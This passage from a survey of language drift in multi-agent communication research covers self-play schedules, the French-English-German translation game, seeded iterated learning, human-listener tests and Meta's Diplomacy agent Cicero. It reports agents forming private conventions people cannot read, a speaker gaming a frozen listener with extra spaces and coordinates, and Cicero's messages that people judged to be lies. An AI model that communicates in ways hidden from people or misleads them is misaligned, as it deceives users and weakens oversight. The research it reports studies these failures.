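Lowe and colleagues give three explanations. Without human examples to give them an initial way to communicate, agents may never get beyond meaningless messages. If they do develop a language, it usually differs greatly from the target language, so learning it does little to prepare them for the target. Later human examples correct only the words they contain, which can leave the language inconsistent.

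An example with three colours shows the last problem. Suppose the target language uses "ba" for red, "bo" for blue and "bi" for green, but self-play has taught the listener that "ba" means blue, "bo" means red and "bi" means green. A human example then teaches it that "ba" means red. Now both "ba" and "bo" mean red, and no word means blue. The human example has corrected one word but made the listener worse at the game.

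If the example comes first, the listener starts self-play interpreting "ba" as red. The speaker can then earn more reward by using "bo" and "bi" for the other colours. Self-play therefore gives those two words meanings without contradicting the example, although it could still swap them. In a similar test with ten values and examples for only some of the words, Lowe and colleagues found that starting with examples produced a language that solved the task and agreed with the examples, while starting with self-play left several words with the same meaning.

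The researchers tested whether self-play would be more useful as a first step if the invented languages had the right structure. They wrote a set of languages with the target's structure, one word for each value, but with different words and word orders. They trained a listener on 50 of these and then gave it examples of the target language. It still needed three times as many examples as a listener trained on agents that had started with examples. In principle, it could have inferred that every language gave each value its own word and used the examples only to work out which word went with which value, but ordinary training did not achieve this.

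Starting with examples may also help agents learn an existing convention through self-play. According to *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020), Lerer and Peysakhovich showed that adding human data to self-play increases the range of starting points from which agents reach such a convention. In the button game of Jacob and colleagues, for example, learning from people first would make "push red" more likely to keep its English meaning.

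### Returning to the human examples

Starting with human examples does not mean that agents should never see them again. Lowe and colleagues compared six schedules:

- Self-play, then human examples.
- Human examples, then self-play.
- A random choice between the two at every step, as in the labelling experiment.
- Human examples, then alternating rounds of self-play and examples.
- The same alternation, but with the speaker's weights frozen during self-play.
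- The same alternation, but with the speaker's weights frozen at random about half the time.

In the image game, training on captions once and then only on self-play did much worse than schedules that alternated between the two. Each round of self-play usually made the listener worse at understanding English, but the next round of captions more than made up for the loss. Lowe and colleagues interpret self-play as regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training examples too closely.

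Freezing the speaker during self-play helped slightly, probably because it kept the speaker from moving away from English. The differences among the other schedules were small, and Lowe and colleagues were unsure whether the same ranking would hold in other tasks.

### Populations of agents

Many possible languages fit a limited set of examples and also earn high reward. When Lowe and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents on the same 10,000 captions with different starting weights, the agents often made different predictions about the same photograph. Their success with partners from other pairs also varied.

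The researchers used this variety to improve the listener in two ways. One method, distillation, trains a single student network to reproduce the predictions of all 50 agents. The other keeps all 50 and takes a majority vote. The student did better than a single agent trained with self-play, which did better than one trained only on captions. The majority vote did best, but it requires running 50 networks. All the pairs learned from the same captions, but a convention that only one pair invented is unlikely to win a vote.

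Gupta, Lanctot and Lazaridou (2021), in *Dynamic population-based meta-learning for multi-agent communication with natural language*, found that the kind of population matters. In their method, the population grows during training:

1. A speaker and a listener learn from human captions and join the population.
2. A separate listener trains with all the speakers so far, in a way that lets it adapt quickly to each. A separate speaker does the same with the listeners.
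3. The newest speaker and listener practise with these two, study the captions again and join the population.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the two separately trained agents finally study the captions once more.

The table compares speakers trained with the same 5,000 captions. BLEU measures how much a speaker's word sequences overlap with a human caption, from 0 to 100.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
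| Captions only | 24.2 |
| Fixed population | 25.4 |
| One pair, with supervised self-play | 26.1 |
| Population with some agents periodically reset | 28.4 |
| Growing population | 29.3 |

The fixed population did slightly worse than a single pair, so having more agents was not enough. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the members of a fixed population gradually adapt to each other and settle on the same private conventions. With the growing population, speakers and listeners from separate training runs understood each other almost as well as agents from the same run.

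Poor English can also score well on BLEU. The speaker from the population with resets had the second-highest average score, but in one example it described a boy "sitting bed and bed and bed".

### Starting from pretrained models

Putting human language first is now easier, because pretrained models have already learned from far more text than these agents did. *Learning to translate by learning to communicate* (Downey, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) starts with a multilingual model and then uses it in an image game. In all four languages tested, including Nepali, which has little training data, one of the paper's two training methods produced better translations than a standard method without the game. *Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities* (2025) treats captioning as a cooperative game and reports better captions than earlier unsupervised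 methods.

Agents' language may not stay readable even if it starts as human language. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) prompts pretrained models to use special variants of language in referential games, and examines how efficient these variants are and how hard they are for outsiders to interpret. It also describes work by Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in which games between people and language models led to more human-like conventions.

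Researchers also continue to study codes invented from scratch. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) calls the referential game a standard benchmark and has a speaker develop a code with itself before pairing it with a listener.

### When human language doesn't fit the game

The argument for starting with examples assumes, as Lowe and colleagues state, that the target language can earn high reward. Self-play can fill the gaps between human examples only if those examples are good moves in the game.

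Suppose that in the world of two boxes and two circles, people call both boxes "aa" and never use "ba". Agents that learn this language perfectly pick the right object three times in four on average, because the listener has to guess between the boxes. Self-play then rewards them for calling one box "ba", which a person would not understand. More examples can't fix this, because no language can both match human usage and earn full reward. Starting with human examples would probably still leave the agents closer to human usage, because they have no reason to change their words for the circles, but in this case further self-play would make them harder for people to understand.

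Lowe and colleagues did not test a target language that was poorly suited to its game. The target language in their object game is ideal, with a separate word for each value. English fits the image game less well, because people wrote the captions to describe a photograph, not to distinguish it from nine others, and a vocabulary of 100 words leaves out many distinctions. This mismatch could explain the poor result when training on captions was followed only by self-play, but the network could also simply have lost some of its English while training on something else.

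A language that works well for people may be difficult for a network. Chaabouni and colleagues found that English words produced less distinct signals in untrained listeners than the long invented messages did. Agents may therefore abandon human words even when those words identify everything in the game.

The amount of human data also matters. Gupta and colleagues found that with 2,000 captions, agents trained only by self-play had the highest success in the image game, although their BLEU score was about 0. With 5,000 captions, agents that combined captions with self-play in a growing population did better. English suited the game equally well in both cases, but with 2,000 captions the agents had not learned enough of it to match those using an invented code. Selecting agents by their success in the game would therefore have favored the unreadable code with 2,000 captions and the more human-like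 one with 5,000.

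## The translation game: measuring and limiting drift away from English

The best-known example of language drift comes from *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), a Facebook paper on training agents to divide a few books, hats and balls by negotiating in English. Each agent knows what the items are worth to itself but not to its partner. If the two agree on a division, each scores the value of its own share, up to 10 points; otherwise, both score 0.

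The agents first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then practised with each other for reward, using REINFORCE. When both agents kept learning, their messages moved away from English. The researchers therefore kept one agent fixed as an imitator of people. The other trained for reward, with one update on the human dialogues after every four reward updates.

One of the garbled messages began "balls have zero to me to me to me". According to Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), a Facebook spokesperson said that such conversations sometimes still ended in deals. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reported that the researchers had only changed the system so that they could read the messages, and had not shut the agents down in alarm, as some newspapers claimed. The Independent quotes Mike Lewis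 as saying that the researchers wanted "bots who could talk to people".

It is unclear whether the garbled messages were a code. The agents might have used the number of repetitions to convey something to each other, or they might have reached deals despite the repetitions. Changing the number of repetitions and checking whether the deal changed would help settle this, but Lewis and colleagues published no such test. The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017), compared the messages to what Google Translate produces from nonsense. He doubted that they resembled a new human language, but thought there was too little information to tell.

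The English stayed readable when one agent was kept fixed. Lewis and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts human messages less well. It rose only from 5.47 to 5.86, and part of the rise may reflect different choices about what to offer. Facebook's *Deal or no deal* reports that most people who negotiated with the agents did not realise they were talking to a bot.

However, the agent had learned to negotiate against a model that imitated people. It beat that model by 7.1 points to 4.2 but lost to real people by 4.3 to 5.0. A stronger version, which also simulated the rest of the conversation before each message, sometimes wrote "Deal" and then made a counter-offer. This behavior frustrated its human partners and was a sign of pragmatic drift.

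### From French to German through English

A negotiator can say many reasonable things at any point, so it is hard to measure how far its language has drifted. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) introduces a game in which every message can be compared with a human version. The speaker reads a French sentence and writes an English one. The listener sees only the English and translates it into German.

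Both agents first learned to translate from TED talks, so they started the game with English as their shared language. They then trained together on picture captions that exist in all three languages. The listener learned from the correct German captions by supervised learning. The speaker trained with REINFORCE, and its reward was

log p(correct German caption | English message)

where p is the probability that the listener gives the caption. The human English captions played no part in this training. Lee and colleagues used them only to measure drift.

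English suits this game because a good English translation contains nearly everything the listener needs. But as in the referential games, the agents could earn just as much reward using other codes.

### What BLEU measures

BLEU, the measure of overlap used earlier for captions, combines word sequences of four lengths. Let p₁ be the share of a translation's words that also occur in the human translation, and let p₂, p₃ and p₄ be the same for sequences of two, three and four words. Then

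BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^¼

where B is 1 unless the translation is shorter than the human one, in which case it is lower. A repeated word counts only as often as it occurs in the human translation.

One caption reads "an old man wearing a black jacket is looking on the table". After reward training, a speaker translated the French version as "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by "table" five more times. Six of the 13 words match the caption, because "table" counts only once. Two of the 12 word pairs and one of the 11 triples also match, but none of the four-word sequences do. A single zero would make the score zero, so researchers normally add up the matches over all test sentences before applying the formula.

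BLEU measures wording, which is only a rough guide to meaning. Lee and colleagues give "a pair of elephants and a large feline" as a valid message for "2 elephants and 1 lion", but the two phrases share only the words "elephants" and "and". A lower score can therefore come from harmless paraphrase as well as drift, so it helps to read the messages too.

### How much English the agents lost

The table shows the main results. Those for speakers that trained for reward are averages over three runs.

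| Training on captions | French to English | French to German |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Listener only, speaker frozen | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Reward only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Reward and image matching | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Reward and language model | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Reward, language model and image matching | 23.65 | 27.87 |
| Direct translation, without English | – | 30.73 |

Reward training improved the German score by 8.2 points but cut the speaker's English score by more than half. Most of the German improvement did not require any drift. With the speaker frozen, training the listener alone added 6.1 points, probably because the listener adapted to captions after learning from talks. Letting the speaker change added only 2.1 points.

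The damage would have been worse without a limit on length. Nothing rewarded the speaker for ending a message, so it tended to repeat the same word. Lee and colleagues therefore cut off each message at the length of the French sentence.

Much of this was structural drift, the loss of grammar, as in "table table table". There was also semantic drift. One speaker used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 captions where the human English had "child", although nothing in its training data connected the two words. The listener had adapted by translating "punk" as *Kind*, the German for "child".

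### Fluent English with the wrong meaning

To keep the messages close to English, Lee and colleagues added a term to the speaker's reward:

β · log p(message)

Here p is the probability a separate language model assigns to the message, and β sets the weight of the term. With a language model trained on WikiText103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the English score recovered to 21.63.

This language model can't check meaning because it never sees the French sentence. The text-only reference model that allowed "dogs" for cats had the same limitation. Lee and colleagues give the example of "democracy is a political system" as a message for "2 elephants and 1 lion". The sentence is fluent, and the agents could succeed with it if the listener had learned to translate it as the animals, but a person wouldn't know that it referred to them.

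Their word counts show a milder form of the same problem, with the language model mainly restoring the small words that make a sentence look like English. On a set of TED talks, the speaker reproduced 72% of the determiners (words like "the") in the human translation with the language model, up from 57% without it. The share of nouns it reproduced hardly changed, from 38% to 39%, and the share of adjectives fell from 32% to 21%.

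The other constraint uses the photographs that the captions describe. A separate model, trained to match pictures with captions, scores how well the English message fits the right photograph, and this score is also part of the speaker's reward. For a photograph of a toddler, a message about a child should score higher than one about a punk. With both constraints, the English score rose to 23.65, and the speaker reproduced 43% of the nouns and 33% of the adjectives. Lee and colleagues found no swaps like "punk" in these messages. With image matching alone, the English score reached only 14.20, so image matching was not a substitute for the language model.

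The two-point gain from the pictures is not much larger than the standard deviations between runs, which were 1.3 and 1.9 points. A significance test favoured the pictures, but it compared sentences from only one run with pictures and one without, so it did not account for variation between runs. The better evidence is that pictures helped with all four language models Lee and colleagues tried.

The choice of text for the language model mattered at least as much. A model trained on captions from another picture collection, MS COCO, raised the English score to 25.05 without image matching and to 26.24 with it. A caption model is easier to use when the agents talk only about pictures. Image matching is similarly limited because it needs a picture for each training sentence and can check only what the picture shows.

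Both constraints also improved the German translations, even though they left the speaker with fewer ways to earn its reward. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints narrowed the search to a more stable set of languages. A listener already trained on English can then keep using what it has learned instead of having to follow a code that keeps changing.

### Learning from a copy that trained for reward

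Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, looked for a method that needs neither a language model nor pictures. They start with a speaker and a listener that have learned from human examples, and call them the students. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Copy both students. The copies are the teachers.
2. Train the teachers together for reward.
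3. Have the teacher speaker write its most probable message for each of many inputs, and train the student speaker briefly to imitate these messages.
4. Freeze the student speaker and train the student listener to understand it.

The idea comes from research on how languages evolve. Each generation learns from a limited number of examples produced by the last, so regular patterns survive more easily than exceptions, which a learner may never pick up. Lu and colleagues created a similar bottleneck by keeping the imitation short. In translation, the teachers trained for 4,000 steps in each round, and the student speaker imitated for 200. This is enough for the student to learn a change that improves many messages, but it will probably miss an odd word that the teacher uses only in certain sentences.

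Two results support this explanation. In most rounds, a separate language model assigned higher probability to the student's messages than to those of the teacher the student had just imitated. In a toy game, the researchers also had the student copy the teacher's full probabilities for every word, which contain much more information than its top choices. Longer imitation then made the student's language worse, as expected if the bottleneck had been filtering out drift.

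The filter favours regular language, though, which need not be English. If a teacher always wrote "punk" for "child", the student could learn the swap as easily as any other word. The method's starting point ties it to English. Lu and colleagues cite earlier theory in which a chain of fresh learners ends up with a language that does not depend on the original one, so they start each student from the previous student. Starting every student from the original pretrained model would be a stronger safeguard, but when they tried this, the agents soon stopped improving at the task.

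### Results in the toy game and in translation

The toy game has 3,125 objects, each with five properties that have five possible values. The target language has a separate word for each of the 25 values, and the listener must reconstruct the object from five words. The agents first learned from ten labelled objects, which left them about 65% accurate, and then trained for reward on 30 others. The researchers used so few labelled objects because agents given more solved the whole game in the target language, leaving no drift to study.

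All the methods reached 100% success on the 30 training objects, so reward on those objects could no longer be used to compare them. On the remaining objects, seeded iterated learning was best at both choosing the right words and reconstructing the objects. Agents trained only for reward, or with supervised self-play, reconstructed more properties than they named correctly, so some of their successes must have relied on wrong words.

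Lu and colleagues used Lee and colleagues' translation game but trained the speaker through a smooth approximation of its words, as Lowe and colleagues did, instead of with REINFORCE. Besides BLEU, they measured how often an image-matching model could use the English message to pick the right photograph out of 20. The table gives averages over five runs, each measured at its best German score.

| Training | German BLEU | English BLEU | Right photograph |
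|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on captions | 15.68 | 29.39 | 21.9% |
| Listener only, speaker frozen | 22.02 | 29.39 | 21.9% |
| Reward only | 27.11 | 14.50 | 9.7% |
| Reward only, with a length limit | 26.94 | 23.41 | 18.9% |
| Supervised self-play | 27.35 | 29.73 | 23.7% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 28.29 | 29.40 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning produced the highest German score and kept the speaker's English score at its starting level. It beat supervised self-play by less than one point on German, and supervised self-play did slightly better on both measures of English. Supervised self-play's result depended on giving the human examples and the reward equal weight. When the examples had a tenth of that weight, the English score fell to 19.16, and when they had five times that weight, the German score fell to 24.64.

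The length limit alone recovered almost nine BLEU points for English, which shows how much repeated words and full stops can lower the score. But the shorter messages were still nearly as improbable under a language model as the long ones.

Lu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty, using a language model trained on captions as the reference. The penalty rewards the speaker for messages to which the reference model assigns high probability, much as Lee and colleagues did, and for varying its messages. The agents did worse on both languages than with no penalty, and Lu and colleagues mainly blame the reward for variety. Without that reward, the agents did better than with no penalty but still drifted more than with seeded iterated learning.

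None of this removed the incentive to drift. When the researchers stopped the imitation rounds after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and trained on reward alone, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept improving.

### Adding human examples for the teacher

Later the same year, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, found a weakness in each of the two best methods. With supervised self-play, the English score held up for about 150,000 steps and then collapsed. At the same point, the updates from the reward and from human translations began to pull the speaker's weights in opposite directions. The researchers suspect this happened because the human translations came from TED talks while the reward came from captions. Relying more on the human translations in training delayed the collapse but made the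 German worse.

Seeded iterated learning did not collapse, but its speaker assigned human translations a lower probability than the speaker from supervised self-play did. Its training used no human examples after pretraining, so the speaker could write acceptable English while gradually drifting away from how people would phrase things.

The combined method trains the teacher on both reward and human translations, while the student still only imitates the teacher. This method avoided the collapse and ended with the highest English score and about the same German score as the other two methods. It also predicted human translations better than plain seeded iterated learning, though not as well as supervised self-play.

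### A listener that adapts to the speaker

In all these translation experiments, the listener is a network that keeps training on the speaker's messages. It can therefore learn to understand "punk", but a person reading the same message would have to rely on ordinary English. The English scores estimate how well a person would understand the messages, but no one had to translate or act on them.

Lu and colleagues asked 22 people to compare pairs of English sentences. When the French was also visible, people preferred translations from seeded iterated learning to those from reward training alone in 88% of comparisons. They preferred them to translations from supervised self-play in 63%, but there were too few comparisons to rule out chance. Human translations were preferred to those from seeded iterated learning more than three quarters of the time. These judgements are relative, so even the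 preferred translation could mislead a reader.

The agents were also very small recurrent networks, with 256 units per layer, and their English was poor even before any training for reward. At that stage, the speaker described "a man in a harness climbing a rock wall" as "a man named after a rock man". After seeded iterated learning, it wrote "a man that the datawall of the datad". Present-day language models start with far better English, so these scores are weak evidence of how fast those models' language would drift.

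*Dialog without Dialog Data* (Cogswell, Lu and colleagues, 2020) used a different game, one that included people in the conversation. An agent asks questions to find out which of several pictures its partner has chosen. The agent first learned from questions people had written about pictures, then trained for reward by guessing. To protect its English, the researchers separated the part that decides what to ask from the part that words it, and froze the second part during reward training.

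When people answered the questions, this agent guessed the right picture 69% of the time, compared with 45% for an agent with ordinary reward training and 23% for one with no reward training. Freezing the wording explained only a small part of the benefit, and the separation of content from wording that the agent learned in pretraining probably mattered more. When a network answered, this agent also did better in five of six versions of the game. In the sixth, which used nine everyday pictures and nine questions, the agent with ordinary reward training did better, at 78% to 53%, but its questions were much less like human ones.

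## Tests with human listeners

Putting a person in the listener's place is the most direct way to test whether people would act correctly on an agent's messages, since BLEU scores can't measure this. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) ran such tests for several ways of training a speaker in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*.

Their referential game uses 10,000 cartoon scenes with two characters, Mike and Jenny, and things such as tents, hats and a bear. Each scene has about six captions written by people. The speaker describes one of two scenes, and the listener has to pick it out. The results below are for 1,000 hard pairs of similar scenes. Human listeners were right 97% of the time when a person who had seen both scenes chose which human caption to send, and 81% of the time when the caption was chosen at random. Each figure comes from only 50 rounds.

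### Five ways to train a speaker

- Reward only: the speaker starts without a language and sends ten symbols from a vocabulary of 100. REINFORCE trains it on whether the listener succeeds.
- Captions only: the speaker learns to imitate human captions. It sees only the target, so it can't tell what sets the target apart from the other scene.
- Reward fine-tuning: the captioning speaker trains further with REINFORCE, which changes the weights that produce its words. One version adds a KL penalty, with the original captioning model as the reference.
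- Captions and reward together: the speaker trains on both at once, with a weight of 0.1 or 1 on the captions.
- Reranking: the captioning model stays frozen and writes 20 candidate sentences. A separate network, which sees both scenes, learns from reward which one to send.

The best reranker gives each candidate sentence s a probability proportional to

p(target | s, both scenes) × p(s | target)

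The first factor is the speaker's estimate of how likely a listener is to pick the target after hearing s, and the second is the captioning model's probability for s. Suppose Mike wears a hat in both scenes, and the captioning model gives "Mike is wearing a hat" a probability of 0.6 and "Jenny is wearing a hat" 0.4. If the speaker's estimates are 0.5 for the first sentence and 0.9 for the second, the products are 0.30 and 0.36, so the speaker ranks the sentence about Jenny higher. A simpler reranker learns to score each sentence directly and does not use the captioning model's probabilities.

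Each speaker trained with a joint listener, which learned at the same time. Lazaridou and colleagues then tested the speakers with a fixed listener, trained beforehand on human captions, and with people, who gave 400 judgements per speaker. The table shows the share of hard pairs on which each listener was right.

| Speaker | Joint listener | Fixed listener | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 0.98 | – | 0.50 |
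| Captions only | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning, no KL penalty | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuning with KL penalty | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| Captions (weight 0.1) and reward | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Captions (weight 1) and reward | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Simpler reranker | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Best reranker | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The four speakers whose wording was shaped by both captions and reward all did better than the captions-only speaker with their partners, but worse with people. Both rerankers did better than the captions-only speaker with every listener. Performance with the fixed listener predicted success with people much better than performance with the joint listener did.

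With 400 judgements, a score near 0.8 has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The best reranker's eight-point lead over captions alone is too large to plausibly be chance. The KL penalty's seven-point gain with human listeners is barely significant by the usual test, and the difference between the two caption weights is too small to distinguish from chance. These estimates treat the judgements as independent and ignore differences between training runs. The reward-only speaker's 0.50 may not have been measured, since Lazaridou and colleagues don't list that speaker among those in the human sessions. A score of 0.50 is chance level, which is the expected result when people have never seen the symbols before.

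### Three kinds of drift

Structural drift, or loss of grammar, was worst in the speaker fine-tuned without a KL penalty. It described one scene as "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. Lazaridou and colleagues measured structural drift by the log probability that a language model assigns to a message. This averaged −8.6 for the captions-only speaker, −11.8 after fine-tuning with the KL penalty and −442 without it.

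The simpler reranker showed semantic drift, or loss of literal meaning, when it sent "the tent is in the tree", apparently using "tree" for the ground. The main measure of drift is the log probability of the message under a model that is also given the target. A second measure counts the words the message shares with the target's human captions. The rerankers score well on the main measure almost automatically because their sentences come from a captioning model. The simpler reranker scored −8.8 on it, compared with −7.7 for captions alone.

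Pragmatic drift occurs when agents stop agreeing with people on what a correct sentence conveys in context. Lazaridou and colleagues estimate it by subtracting human listeners' success from the joint listener's success. The difference is 0.11 for the simpler reranker and −0.03 for the best one.

The gap between a joint listener's accuracy and people's is a crude measure of pragmatic drift. Garbled or false sentences also widen it, so a large gap need not mean drift. A small gap doesn't rule drift out either, because the networks understood English less well than people did. When the speaker sent randomly chosen true captions, people were right 81% of the time and a joint listener 74%. Private conventions could therefore make up for a network's poor English and leave no gap.

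### True captions with private meanings

To isolate pragmatic drift, Lazaridou and colleagues let a speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target. Every message was therefore fluent and true, and reward could change only which caption the speaker sent. The two agents' networks for processing pictures are normally frozen, but in two versions reward also trained one or both of them.

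| What reward could change in the speaker's choice and the agents' vision | Joint listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of caption | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Choice of caption and the speaker's vision | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Choice of caption and both agents' vision | 0.96 | 0.88 |

In one test game, the speaker sent "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both scenes. People had to guess, but the joint listener picked the right scene. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the agents had come to use the sentence to mean something more specific, such as Mike having a yellow hat, or even to indicate the picture's brightness, but they did not establish which. A test that changed the hat's colour or the picture's brightness and checked whether the listener's choice changed would help to settle this.

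Agents can convey information through their choice among several true captions. Two agents could agree to use the caption about the hat for the brighter scene and the caption about the bear for the darker one, and both captions would still be true. A penalty on unusual wording would not prevent this, because people wrote every caption.

The paper gives no sample size for the human scores in this experiment. If there were again 400 judgements per speaker, the fall from 0.92 to 0.88 is slightly too small to rule out chance. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the joint listener's rise, which is based on 1,000 pairs, or for the change in the gap between the two listeners, from −0.04 to 0.08. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the agents found information in true captions that people did not, but weaker evidence that the captions became less useful to people.

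### Training with a listener that stays the same

A listener that doesn't learn can't adopt a new convention. When Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four of their speakers using rewards from the fixed listener, human success rose from 0.69 to 0.75 for fine-tuning with a KL penalty and from 0.81 to 0.86 for the simpler reranker. It barely changed for the best reranker, at 0.87, and fell from 0.71 to 0.68 for training on captions and reward together. None of these changes is clearly beyond chance on its own, assuming the same number of judgements.

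The fixed listener's score also predicted human success less well once that listener supplied the reward. It scored 0.93 with the simpler reranker, seven points above people, although the two scores had matched when that speaker trained with a joint listener. The speaker had presumably learned some of the fixed listener's peculiarities.

Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) provide stronger evidence for a frozen listener in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*. They used REINFORCE to further train a model that had learned to imitate captions from the web. The listener was CLIP, a network that matches text to pictures, which had to find the target among 100 photographs. People then used the captions to pick the target from ten similar photographs. They succeeded 36.2% of the time with the original model's captions and 47.6% with the retrained model's.

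The captions that people had written for the web did slightly worse, at 42.8%. With 500 sets of photographs, this difference could be chance, but the improvement over the original model is much larger than chance would explain. The retrained model's BLEU score almost halved, from 7.3 to 3.9. When one web caption read "digital art selected for the #", the original model reproduced it exactly, while the retrained model wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". Moving away from human sentences can therefore help people when those sentences were written for another purpose.

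Gupta and colleagues tested another way to prevent private conventions, the growing population of partners described earlier. They ran 1,000 games in which agents spoke to human listeners and 400 in which humans spoke to agent listeners. Agents from the growing population came closest to the success of two people playing together. Participants did not know which agent they were playing with and never met the same one twice in a row, so they couldn't learn an agent's private conventions, such as calling cats "onions".

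### Spaces and coordinates

The newest of these tests shows how a speaker can exploit a frozen listener. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) trained Molmo, a model that handles pictures and text, to describe one object in a photograph. Some speakers trained with a copy of Molmo that pointed at the object. Others trained with a version that had learned to predict where a listener looks after each word, using recordings of people's eye movements. People then heard the descriptions read aloud and clicked on the object. The table gives averages over 800 photographs, with three people per description and three training runs for each retrained speaker.

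| Speaker | Average words | People found the object |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 15.4 | 75.2% |
| Reward if the pointing listener succeeds | 18.1 | 86.0% |
| Reward if the predicted gaze ever reaches the object | 9.5 | 80.0% |
| Reward as the predicted gaze gets closer | 4.0 | 75.5% |
| People | 3.4 | 92.5% |

Wright and Suhr highlight a reduction to 4.0 words and a rise to 80.0% success, but these figures come from two different speakers. Using predicted gaze made descriptions shorter without making them harder to understand. Rewarding only success produced the descriptions that people understood best, but these descriptions were much longer than human ones.

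Another speaker earned reward whenever the pointing listener's guess moved closer to the object. It put double spaces in 53% of its descriptions. It also sometimes put spaces inside words, which disrupted the spoken version. Wright and Suhr suspect that the extra spaces gave the listener more chances to find the object without adding meaning. A frozen listener may also already be able to interpret descriptions that people can't. In another version, 0.8% of the descriptions were simply coordinates, which Molmo can interpret but people would not use.

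The KL penalty prevented a worse failure. When Wright and Suhr removed it from one speaker, the reward rose late in training while the descriptions shrank to one or two tokens. This version also did worse when a separate model was the listener.

With that same separate model, a speaker that had learned from about 88 human descriptions did almost as well as the most successful speaker trained for reward, and it used far fewer words. It succeeded 60.3% of the time with an average of 3.3 words, compared with 61.9% and 19.7 words. Adding a gaze reward after the human examples lowered success to between 55% and 60%. People did not test these speakers, and the reward settings had not been adjusted for them.

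### Cicero

All these games have a single correct answer, and both players want the listener to find it. In *Diplomacy*, by contrast, seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. They negotiate in private before each turn and then move simultaneously, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, describes Cicero, an agent Meta introduced in 2022 that plays the game in English.

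Cicero separates choosing its moves from writing its messages. Its dialogue model, with 2.7 billion parameters, first learned from internet text and then from human games containing 12.9 million messages. A separate planner tells it which moves to write about. The connection works as follows:

1. Another model labels each human message with the moves that the message implies for the writer and the reader. It learned to do this from games in which the players appeared to be telling the truth.
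2. The dialogue model learns to write each human message when given its label, the state of the game and the conversation so far.
3. During play, the planner predicts what the other players will do and chooses Cicero's moves. It also selects moves for the other player that would help Cicero and that the other player might plausibly make.
4. The dialogue model receives these moves in place of the label and writes a message. If the plan is to enter Bulgaria with the other player's help, it might write "Could you support me into BUL in return?"

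The players' actual moves would have made poor labels, because people lie and change their minds. On a small test set, the chosen labels matched the messages 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

Reinforcement learning trained the planner through games without any dialogue, so reward never changed the dialogue model's weights. The planner could still have learned moves that people found strange. Earlier agents trained purely by self-play had done badly alongside human players, even in games without dialogue, because their moves did not fit human expectations. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore used a KL penalty to keep the planner close to human play.

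Experts rated messages for 126 situations. Given only the conversation, a language model wrote messages consistent with Cicero's plan 76% of the time. Adding the state of the game raised this to 83%, and adding the planned moves raised it to 93%.

Several filters then checked each message. A group of 16 classifiers caught 83% of nonsensical messages in a small test. Another filter caught 65% of messages that contradicted the planned moves, though it rejected 24% of all messages. A third estimated how the other players would react and rejected messages that would make Cicero's plan less successful, for example by revealing an attack to its victim. In 62% of comparisons, experts preferred the messages that this filter accepted.

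Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of their opponents was an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Nobody wrote during a game that they thought an opponent was a machine.

### Did the words help Cicero win?

A high score can come from good moves alone. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 more games in which people knew an AI was taking part. Cicero won 20. In another 180 games, copies of Cicero played each other, and some could send messages. The most useful kind of real message added about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, compared with random messages from old games. The uncertainty ranged from a loss of 0.5 to a gain of 0.9. Playing as France instead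 of Russia added 2.8. The games between copies don't show how much Cicero's messages helped it against people.

To measure persuasion, the researchers asked human players for their planned moves before each negotiation. They counted an attempt as successful if the player then made a suggested move that had not been in the plan. Cicero persuaded people in 10.9% of its attempts, while people persuaded each other in 21.1% of theirs. Cicero's English may not be the only reason for the gap, because players became fairly good at recognising Cicero and may have been less willing to cooperate with a machine.

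People marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages to them as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. Yet an automatic check flagged only 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people as breaking a commitment, about half the rate for messages between people. Only about half of the flagged cases were real, so the comparison is rough.

One explanation for this mismatch is that Cicero reconsiders its moves after every message and plays whatever it planned last. "I will support you" can therefore match the plan when Cicero sends it and be false a minute later. People hear the sentence as a promise, though it is closer to a report of Cicero's current plan. This resembles pragmatic drift, but reward did not cause it, since the dialogue model learned only from people.

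### Criticism of Cicero's honesty

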